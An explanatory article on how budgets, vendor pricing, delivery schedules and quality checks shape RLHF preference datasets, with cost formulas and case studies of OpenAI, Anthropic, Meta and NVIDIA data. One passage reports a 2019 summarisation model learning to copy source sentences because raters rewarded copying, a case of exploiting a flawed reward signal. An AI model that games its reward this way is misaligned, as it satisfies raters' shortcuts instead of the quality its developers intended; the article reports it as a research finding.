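# How annotation budgets and vendor contracts shape preference datasets

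## What a preference dataset is and what determines its cost

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these datasets to train models to give answers that people prefer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some judgements come from ordinary users and some from other AI models, but developers buy many of them from companies called vendors. Vendors recruit and pay raters, check their work and sell the results. A rater is anyone who is paid to compare or score model responses.

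Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Nathan Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Nobody has a formula for what people want from a chatbot, so developers use these comparisons instead.

### From a comparison to a training signal

According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a preference dataset contains at least prompts, two responses to each prompt, and a record of which response the rater preferred. A prompt and its responses make up an item, and one rater's answer on an item is a judgement. Redundancy is the number of raters who judge the same item, so a redundancy of three gives three judgements per item. Public datasets range from about 10,000 to 300,000 examples, and developers disagree on how many are needed for a good result.

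In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives a typical item. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater picks the first. The preferred response only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong when the prompt is hard.

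The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model with one extra output that gives each response a numerical score. Raters supply choices and not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

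P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same answer, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset more probable under this formula. It tries to reduce the loss on each judgement, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A judgement for B, the less probable choice, also produces a larger correction, lowering the score gap about 2.7 times as much as a judgement for A raises it. These corrections cancel out when 73 of every 100 judgements favour A, so the score gap is an estimate of how unevenly raters' choices would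 split. An item with only one judgement shows no split, so the reward model has to learn the strength of the preference from similar items elsewhere in the dataset.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score as the language model drifts from its starting point. Raters never see most of these answers, so a consistent error in their judgements can pass into the finished model unnoticed. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It relies on the same judgements and, in its original form, the same Bradley-Terry formula.

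### Binary choices, graded scales and ties

The simplest question to ask a rater is whether response A or response B is better. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. On a five-point scale, the options are that A is much better, A is better, the two are about the same, B is better, or B is much better. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert treats both the number of points and the tie option as design choices that change the resulting data.

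Developers usually reduce the grades to a plain choice before training, so most of their detail never reaches the reward model. Meta tried to keep that detail in Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss, which required a wider score gap for strong preferences than for weak ones. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. Developers can still use the grades to decide which items to keep.

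Ties are harder to handle because the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for "about the same". A developer who uses it can either force raters to choose or let them declare ties and then discard those items.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what forcing does. They start from an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967 in which raters declare a tie when the difference is too small for them to notice:

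P(A wins) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + θ × e^s(B))

θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. At θ = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At θ = 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. If the true gap is 1, about 47.5% of raters choose the better response, 11% choose the worse one and 41.5% call it a tie. Without the tie option, if the undecided raters flip a coin, as Liu and colleagues assume, the better response gets about 68% of the choices. A reward model that fits Bradley-Terry to those choices still ranks the two responses correctly, but it learns a gap of 0.77 instead of 1.

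Assuming a coin flip is generous, because raters who settle close calls by picking the longer answer would add a consistent bias that more data would not average out. The experiments by Liu and colleagues also used ties that language models had labelled, because human datasets with ties are scarce and expensive to make.

Discarding ties has a more visible cost. If a judgement costs $5 and a fifth of the items end in discarded ties, each usable judgement costs $6.25. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar responses, and call the practice wasteful because the judgements were expensive to collect. But they also found that adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO reduced its performance on translation and summarisation, which is a reason to discard them. Performance did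 not fall when they used formulas that include a tie outcome. They identified the near-equal pairs with automatic scores, so the result does not settle how ties from paid raters would affect training.

### The budget identity

A fixed budget ties the size of a dataset to the care that goes into each item. Let B be the budget, g the cost of preparing one item, c the price of one judgement and r the number of raters per item. The number of items n is

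n = B / (g + rc)

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) used the same accounting for online labelling work in general. Adding a new example costs its preparation plus one label, while labelling an existing example again costs only the label.

For preference data, preparation means writing or selecting a prompt and running a model to produce the responses. Developers want most of this data to be on-policy, meaning the responses come from the current version of the model being trained or a closely related one. They therefore cannot prepare items long in advance, and data delivered late may contain responses from a model they have already replaced.

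The price of a judgement has parts of its own:

c = (hourly wage × minutes per judgement / 60) + checking + vendor margin

Checking includes second reviews and gold questions, items with known answers that a vendor mixes into ordinary work to test raters. Vendors seldom disclose their margins, but some figures have leaked. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarised a report by the news site The Information on the finances of Mercor, which supplies OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor also sells model evaluations and other expert work, so these figures are only a rough guide to the price of a comparison.

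In an illustrative example, a developer has $500,000 and pays a vendor $5 per judgement. Of that, $3 goes to the rater, who earns $30 an hour and spends six minutes on each judgement. Checking costs $0.50, and the vendor keeps the remaining $1.50, or 30% of the price. With g = 0, the budget buys one judgement each for 100,000 items, or three each for about 33,000. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

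| Illustrative case, budget $500,000 | Price per judgement | Items with one judgement | Items with three judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes at $30 an hour | $5.00 | 100,000 | 33,333 |
| Three minutes, vendor keeps 30% | $2.86 | 175,000 | 58,333 |
| Three minutes, contract price stays the same | $5.00 | 100,000 | 33,333 |
| Six minutes, each item costs $5 to prepare | $5.00 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
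| Six minutes at $400 an hour, vendor keeps 30% | $57.86 | 8,642 | 2,881 |

Halving the minutes per judgement does not double the dataset, because checking still costs $0.50 a judgement. The developer may gain nothing from the faster work. If the contract fixes the price at $5 and the vendor pays raters by the hour, the vendor's share rises from $1.50 to $3. If the vendor pays raters $3 per task, a rater who works twice as fast earns $60 an hour instead of $30. In both cases the developer receives the same number of judgements, but raters spend half as long on each.

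Preparation costs affect the tradeoff between labelling more items and using more raters per item. On a fixed budget, going from one rater to three cuts the number of items to a third if items are free to prepare, but only to a half if each item costs $5 to prepare. Extra judgements therefore become relatively cheaper as preparation costs rise. Whether they are worth buying depends on how often raters make mistakes and how much new items improve the reward model.

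The last row of the table uses an expert wage of $400 an hour, which recruiters were advertising for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that wage, the developer gets fewer than a tenth as many items as it would with raters paid $30 an hour, so it has to decide which prompts need a lawyer.

Prices can also be far below $5. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large dataset for reward models, estimates the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. The estimate probably understates the true cost, since some of the researchers annotated without pay and an in-house team pays no vendor margin. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months. At $0.70 each, $500,000 would pay for about 714,000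 annotations, but the same team would need more than four and a half years to produce them at 3,000 a week.

Delivery dates therefore limit a dataset, just as money does. In the base case of the table, 100,000 judgements of six minutes each take 10,000 hours. To deliver within six weeks, the vendor needs about 42 people working 40 hours a week. A vendor that can find only half that many people must extend the schedule or get each judgement done in three minutes. A throughput target passes that pressure on to raters by requiring a certain number of judgements per hour or week, or by limiting the time per task.

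The developer chooses r, the number of judgements per item. If r is more than one, the developer also needs either an aggregation rule, such as majority vote, to turn conflicting answers into one training label, or a way to keep the disagreement in the data. The choice between general raters and experts affects the wage, and the time allowed per task affects the minutes. Saving on any of these frees money for more items, but the formula has no term for the effect on the quality of the judgements.

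*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human labels with AI feedback, which means preference labels from a model instead of a person. It calculates the total cost by multiplying the number of pairs in each group by that group's price and adding the results. Its worked example assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from a language model that humans guide with examples, and $0.01 for automatic filtering. A $50,000 budget spent entirely on human labels buys 100,000 of them. The paper suggests instead spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 model labels and several million filtered pairs. This plan exceeds the budget, because the model labels alone would use up the second $25,000. The calculation also uses a price per pair, which doesn't show how many people judged each pair.

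### Why contracts are hard to observe

Few of the quantities in the identity are public for any commercial model. Lambert, who has commissioned human data at the AI company Hugging Face, says default contract terms often forbid buyers to release the data. He ranks human data collection among the most opaque parts of RLHF. Outsiders also don't normally see the detailed instructions for raters that buyers and vendors agree on. Shen and colleagues observed in 2024 that technical reports on leading models stress the quality of their preference data but give little or no detail about it. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The chip company NVIDIA comes closest with its HelpSteer datasets.

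The evidence covers separate parts of the process. Buyers and vendors sometimes describe prices, schedules and checks, though both have reputations to protect. Dataset papers record how many people judged each item and how often they disagreed, mostly for projects whose makers wanted to publish. Journalists and court records document pay and time limits from the raters' side, usually without access to the data the raters produced. Theory and controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an extra judgement or a different payment rule, but often on simpler tasks than comparing two long answers. Tests of reward models measure the damage from bad labels, but researchers often create those labels by flipping good ones at random. Lambert describes the link from data to a model's behaviour as largely unaudited, so any estimate of how a contract's price affects the finished model has to combine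 results from different projects.

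## What buyers and vendors say about contracts, prices and checks

Lambert gives the most detailed public account of how a developer buys preference data. He describes a fairly small contract, about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers judgements in weekly batches over six weeks.

### A six-week purchase

Vendors are short of raters, so they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, and new customers may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Even with a signed contract, Lambert says, some vendors supplied what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Buyers can also lose a supplier to a competitor. After Meta struck a deal worth about $15 billion with Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, in 2025, other developers scrambled to secure their own supplies, according to *The Data Factory*, a Cognitive Revolution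 podcast interview with Manu Sharma, chief executive of the vendor Labelbox.

The two sides then agree on long instructions for the raters, which set priorities and cover awkward cases. They also set a schedule. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and a developer has to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. If the developer later decides that its model isn't ready, it often can't just postpone the work.

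The first batches are for calibration, in which the developer looks for places where raters misread the task and the vendor corrects them. Lambert expects buyers to throw out more of these batches than of later ones. He gives no discard rate, but even a modest one raises the price per judgement kept. The 100,000 judgements at $5 in the earlier example come to about 16,700 a week if spread over six weeks. If the developer discards half of the first two weeks' work, about 83,300 judgements remain, at $6 each.

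The developer hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. In his newsletter article *Futures of the data foundry business model* (Interconnects, 2024), Lambert recalls that his team at Hugging Face saw no such improvement on its tests the first time it bought human preferences. The contract had weeks left, so raters kept comparing responses from models the team had little confidence in. Lambert blames his team's lack of preparation, not the raters. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data they never use in a finished model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

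The developer is in a hurry because it needs on-policy data. Each new version of the model makes different mistakes, so comparisons of the old version's responses are less informative about the new one. A second opinion on a disputed item may arrive after the model that wrote the responses has been replaced, and waiting for it would delay the next round of training. The developer therefore has a reason to spend money on new items instead of relabelling old ones, even when it suspects some labels are wrong. Lambert notes that buying human-written example answers is less urgent, because those don't have to come from the current model.

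### Known prices and how vendors charge

Few prices per comparison are public, and most are estimates. The best known is for Llama 2, for which Meta bought more than a million comparisons. In Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, from February 2024, Lambert repeats an estimate of $6 million to $10 million that he and others made on a podcast when the model came out in 2023, extrapolating from the price per comparison in publicly known contracts. That is at most $6 to $10 per comparison, and Meta may have paid less, since a customer ordering a million can bargain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a much lower in-house cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

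Even a genuine price list can be hard to interpret. In the September 2024 article, Interconnects printed a lightly altered Scale AI quote that listed prices per example. Basic instructions were fairly cheap and a scientific report was extremely expensive. Lambert couldn't tell whether a unit meant one response or a whole conversation. The difference matters because a $10 conversation with five comparisons would work out to $2 per comparison.

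Vendors commonly charge by the task. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Surge AI* that the vendor bills for each task or sells bundles, and adjusts the price for difficulty and expertise. Scale AI's *Introducing Rapid* advertises a self-service product with prices per label, "not hourly rates", and no minimum order. Under such prices, the vendor or the rater absorbs the extra time spent on a hard item, and the buyer's invoice doesn't show how long each judgement took.

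In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training six leading models from that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. Vendor revenue was about 3.1 times higher.

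That ratio depends on an uneven comparison. Zhu and Kang count only the final training run of each model, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. But their figure for vendor revenue includes sales of data for experiments, abandoned projects and models outside the six. Some of that revenue is unrelated to language models, since Scale AI also has a defence business. If the developers' total computing bill for research and training was more than 3.1 times the cost of the final runs, computing was the larger expense.

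Zhu and Kang's finding that data labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 is less credible. Scale AI's revenue was running at about $750 million a year in late 2023, according to a Forbes report that Interconnects quotes, and Zhu and Kang cite 2024 revenue of about $870 million. Even if all vendors had sold only $250 million of data in 2023, 88-fold growth would have meant $22 billion in 2024. Zhu and Kang say the result is largely due to Mercor, which grew from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue. One small company can dominate an average of growth rates, but not the growth of total spending.

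Neither calculation isolates preference data. The Cognitive Revolution cites Sharma as saying that by mid-2025, every Western frontier developer was spending more than $1 billion a year on training data. Labelbox sponsored the podcast and sells such data, so it benefits if demand appears high. Sharma also said developers were moving away from preference labels and increasingly wanted practice environments, in which a model attempts a task and an automatic grader scores the result, with human experts defining what good work looks like. Total spending on data can therefore rise while spending on comparisons stays flat or falls.

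### OpenAI and Scale AI in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one early purchase in unusual detail. OpenAI used judgements from Scale AI to train GPT-2, then its main language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters picked the best of four responses to each prompt, which let them judge more responses for each long prompt they read. The style tasks needed about 5,000 comparisons each, and the main summarisation models used 60,000.

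For summarisation, OpenAI collected judgements while the model was training so raters would see its latest responses. The software kept at least 1,000 items waiting for raters and paused training when judgements fell behind. Scale AI typically had about 30 minutes to return an answer, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). According to Scale AI's *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, the company could deliver roughly 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, 60,000 comparisons take 12 hours.

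OpenAI had some evidence that fresh data was worth the effort. Raters preferred Reddit summaries from a model trained with it 64% of the time over those from a model trained only on comparisons of the original GPT-2's responses. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such results were noisy.

The deadline ruled out having raters check each other's work, a common way to maintain quality, so Scale AI used gold questions instead, according to its November 2019 account. A few trusted raters learned the task from OpenAI's instructions and then judged a large number of items. Scale AI kept the items on which several of them agreed and hid these among the freelancers' ordinary work. It varied how many each freelancer saw, partly according to its confidence in that person, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

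The gold questions contained responses from the original GPT-2, so they became distinguishable from real items as training changed the model. Scale AI chose questions on which trusted raters agreed, so it had little way to test how freelancers handled close calls. By the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's judgements might already have been used to train the reward model. OpenAI often discovered drops in quality only after a training run had finished.

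The checks also added to the cost. Scale AI collected answers to gold questions, which OpenAI never used for training, and threw away work from raters who failed. In a short project, these extra judgements could easily outnumber the ones OpenAI needed. Ziegler and colleagues report only the judgements they used and note that customers don't see these details.

The summarisation model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text, to the model's summaries. OpenAI's researchers, however, found the human-written summaries accurate and thought they captured the overall message better.

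OpenAI had told raters to penalise summaries containing information that was not in the text, but had not told them to penalise copying. Copying is an easy way to avoid errors. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 19 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries. That explains why raters would choose a copied sentence over a bad paraphrase, but not why they would choose it over a good human summary. OpenAI inferred from the raters' choices that they wanted to work as quickly as possible and had adopted a rule of thumb, "if the summary copies, then select it." But OpenAI had also written the instructions and set the deadline, which could also have led raters to prefer copying.

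The comparisons with human-written summaries used a majority vote of three raters, but this did not expose the problem because a majority vote cannot correct a shortcut that most raters share. Doubling the training data from 30,000 to 60,000 judgements didn't clearly help either. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained on more judgements only 40% of the time.

OpenAI had five raters judge 5% of the items. Two researchers then judged a sample of 100 of these, which produced the following agreement rates.

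| Who judged the same four responses | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. A rule that raters shared but the researchers rejected would produce this pattern, although the figure for agreement between raters and researchers has a margin of five percentage points either way. A buyer who looked only at agreement between raters would have thought the summaries were the more reliable dataset. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but the breakdown in its appendix lists those numbers as agreement between pairs of raters.

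OpenAI decided to collect future data in batches, with time for checks between them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for a new set of Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They recruited raters through the labelling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge and the freelance platform Upwork, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. New raters practised on shared items, where the researchers sometimes explained their own choices, and had to meet minimum standards for speed and agreement. Before comparing two summaries, raters read each one without seeing the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements by video.

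On one subset of items, raters and researchers agreed 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries and would agree half the time by guessing. Still, raters no longer agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other. The improvement can't all be attributed to the change in schedule, because OpenAI also changed the training, the interface and its relationship with raters.

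Even with the longer schedule, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI usually collected one judgement per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". They did so although they found that a majority vote of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI continued to manage a small team directly for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them with a screening test, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

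### AI reviewers and first-pass acceptance

Vendors no longer need a second person to check every judgement. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*, a June 2026 blog post, describes Archie, a system in which AI agents check each piece of work against the project's rules. Human experts set the standards and review unusual cases. Scale AI adjusts the agents' instructions until their decisions match a set of ideal examples, and uses the agents only once they perform as well as expert reviewers. Other agents look for careless work and for answers that raters may have taken from a language model. Lambert had already written in 2024 that buyers found it increasingly hard to be sure that people had produced the data they paid for.

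In 2019, Scale AI used hidden questions to estimate how good a rater was. An AI reviewer can check the judgements themselves, quickly enough to meet a tight deadline. This could make checking much cheaper, but Scale AI gives no cost or error rate for the AI reviewer Archie. An AI reviewer could also share a bias with the raters, such as a preference for longer answers, and approve the judgements that most need correcting.

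Scale AI says AI developers accept 97% of its data on the first pass. The company does not define acceptance, state how many items customers inspect or give a separate figure for preference comparisons. Even with a clear definition, the acceptance rate would not measure accuracy, because it also depends on how many errors the buyer notices.

Suppose a buyer never rejects a correct judgement. If 97% of judgements are correct and the buyer catches every mistake, it accepts 97% of the judgements. If 85% are correct and the buyer catches one mistake in five, it still accepts 97%, but about 12% of the accepted judgements are wrong. If 70% are correct and the buyer catches one mistake in ten, it again accepts 97%, and about 28% of the accepted judgements are wrong.

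Preference data is also hard to check because the buyer's own staff often disagree. OpenAI's researchers chose the same summary only 73% of the time in 2020. If they had accepted a judgement only when it matched a researcher's own choice, they would have rejected about a quarter of the work. A 97% acceptance rate must therefore reflect a looser standard or tasks with clearer answers. For instance, buyers may check whether a rater followed the instructions. The raters who favoured copied sentences in 2019 could have passed such a check, because the instructions didn't mention copying.

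Time pressure can also raise acceptance rates. A developer about to start a training run has less reason to send back doubtful work if the replacement will arrive too late. A vendor that tunes its AI reviewers to a customer's requirements may also improve more at passing that customer's inspection than at judging responses.

Buyers do not appear to rely on such figures alone. At a 2026 industry conference organised by AI Engineer, a speaker named Cai said that AI developers use 20 to 30 vendors each because they doubt that any one supplier can maintain quality as volume grows (AI Engineer, 2026). Other markets have dealt with similar doubts through independent grading. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) gives the example of grain, whose buyers and sellers argued constantly about quality until US government grades and futures contracts set common standards. By contrast, a customer's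 acceptance of training data is a private arrangement, and another customer might reject the same data.

### How marketing and research describe the same work

The 2019 project offers a rare chance to compare a vendor's publicity with a customer's research. Scale AI's marketing page, *Annotation and Collection for Content & Language*, quotes Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI praising the company for working closely with his team to adjust its quality checks. Irving also co-wrote the 2019 paper, which identifies data quality as the likely limiting factor in the experiments. The two statements are compatible, because Scale AI built a new checking system for OpenAI but raters who passed through it still rewarded copying.

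Vendors know their own procedures, and specific details such as a 30-minute deadline are easier to believe when the customer reports them too. But these details don't show whether the raters' judgements were good. OpenAI checked that by having its researchers read the summaries and make the same comparisons themselves. Most buyers have little reason to publish the results of such checks, particularly if they paid for data that failed, so bad purchases are probably underreported.

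## What dataset papers record about rater numbers and disagreement

Some AI developers describe their preference data in research papers. These papers rarely mention prices, but several give a reason for the number of raters, such as cost or speed.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports using rankings of responses to 33,207 training prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 162,000 comparisons from raters' conversations with Anthropic's models. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1,418,091 comparisons.

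NVIDIA released three related datasets of judgements it had bought. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same responses. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA extended the method to 40,476 items and hired specialists for science, code and 13 languages other than English.

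A later human dataset, Community Alignment, is probably larger. Its raters pick the best of four responses, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). *PLURAL* (2026) used part of the dataset and counted 86,636 rows from India and Brazil alone, including only prompts that the raters wrote themselves. Each row may be a pair rather than a choice, since picking the best of four gives three pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) turned 3,144 choices into 9,432 comparisons this way. The table below omits the dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* because models supplied many of its labels, following guidelines written for human raters.

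NVIDIA reports agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa instead of a percentage. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The weighted version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Who they were | Agreement | Ties and disagreement | Reason given for the design |
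|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Usually 1 | Freelancers from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | 72% between raters | Nine-point confidence scale | More labels in the time available |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI | 33,207 training prompts with 4 to 9 responses each | Mostly 1 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 72.6% between raters | Usually only one ranking, so nothing to reconcile | Cost |
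| Helpful and harmless data, Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons | 1, the person in the conversation | Mostly US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | About 63% between raters and researchers | Drops the weakest preferences | Return on investment |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons | 1 in the procedure described | Raters who had passed several tests | Higher when one response is clearly better | Forced choice, with "unsure" in the weakest grade | More varied prompts |
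| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | 10,681 prompts with 2 responses each | 3 to 5, average 3.41 | About 1,000 US raters from Scale AI | Kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end | Keeps the three closest judgements, drops items with a wide spread | Better agreement, at a higher cost per item |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 7,118 pairs | 3 to 5 | Raters from Scale AI | Kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering | As above, and drops items that average zero | Same collection as HelpSteer2 |
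| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | Over 6,400 raters from Scale AI and Translated | Kappa 0.890 after filtering | As above, but releases items that average zero | Harder tasks need specialists |
| Community Alignment | At least 86,636 rows | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Raters in India, Brazil and elsewhere | – | Keeps overlapping judgements | Study of differing preferences |

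### Why most projects buy one judgement per item

OpenAI lists among InstructGPT's limitations that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor "for cost reasons". It adds that repeated labels could reveal where raters disagree, and that training on the average preference may be wrong in those cases. For example, when text affects a minority group, the preferences of that group's members might deserve more weight. In the same paper, however, OpenAI reports that collecting the data and training InstructGPT cost a fraction of what it had spent on GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on. OpenAI could presumably have afforded repeated labels, but they would have left less money or time for new prompts.

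Datasets with one rater per item usually still include some items labelled more than once. In the summarisation project, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to find disagreements and give feedback.

In Anthropic's design, raters chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The design made second opinions harder to get, because a second rater would have had to read someone else's conversation and guess what that person wanted.

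Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return on investment comparable to that of a smaller dataset with more checking. Crowds usually judge well because many people answer the same question and their errors cancel out. In Anthropic's data, errors could cancel only across similar items, and at first about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which raters to keep by spot-checking their writing, which was easier than checking their judgements, and guessed that good writers would also be good judges.

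When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 items, the choices matched about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had not expected raters to check facts, and raters often preferred responses with broken web links.

Meta also had each rater write a prompt and then choose between two responses. It preferred this to more elaborate formats because binary choices allowed the greatest variety of prompts. Meta did some of its checking before the work began, including a screening test in which candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

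Raters also graded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices that raters called "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those they called "negligibly better" or were unsure about. Because each item had only one judgement, Meta could not tell whether the hard-to-predict choices were careless, were made with almost no preference, or reflected real differences in taste.

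### How InstructGPT gets many pairs from one reading

A rater reads four to nine responses to a prompt and ranks them. OpenAI then splits the ranking into pairs. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. For example, a ranking of B, D, A, C from best to worst gives B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C and A over C. A rater who judged those six pairs separately would read 12 responses, counting repeats, instead of four. With nine responses, the rater would read 72 instead of nine.

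However, the pairs are not independent. A rater who misreads B and wrongly ranks it first can get three of the six pairs wrong through one mistake. Some pairs also add no information, since B over A follows from B over D and D over A. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking carries at most as much information as about 4.6 yes-or-no answers. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, equivalent to about 18.5 such answers, so their 36 pairs carry at most about half the information that 36 separate comparisons could.

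This overlap caused trouble in training. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, which means it learned quirks of the training items that did not help it predict new choices. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect studying it eight times. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

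loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × (sum of ln P over all pairs)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. Under this rule, a prompt with 36 pairs has no more weight than a prompt with six. The reward model then predicted held-out choices much better, and training took less compute because the model processed each response only once.

Meta later got extra pairs by adding an edited response to some items, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The edited response ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one. That gives three pairs instead of one, although someone has to write the edit.

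### How NVIDIA filters three to five judgements

The original HelpSteer dataset had one rater per response. NVIDIA moved to at least three for HelpSteer2 because early tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters judged the item. Items averaged 3.41 raters, so this happened for about a fifth of them.

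Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation and removed work from raters who often disagreed with others. NVIDIA kept the three closest judgements on each item and dropped the roughly 10% of items where even those were more than two points apart. Together, the two companies excluded about half of all annotations.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters chose a grade from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because NVIDIA wanted raters to look for small differences instead of choosing a neutral grade. Raters could still say that neither response was valid. NVIDIA again kept the three closest grades, dropped items with a spread of more than two, and rounded the average to a whole number. It excluded items that averaged zero from training. The first two examples below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last is illustrative.

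| Grades on one item | Three closest | Spread | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Dropped |
| −3, −2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept, second response better |

A majority vote would have given the second item to the first response, two to one, but NVIDIA treats the item as too uncertain to use. The third item looks unanimous after filtering, although two of the five raters preferred the other response and one of them thought it was much better.

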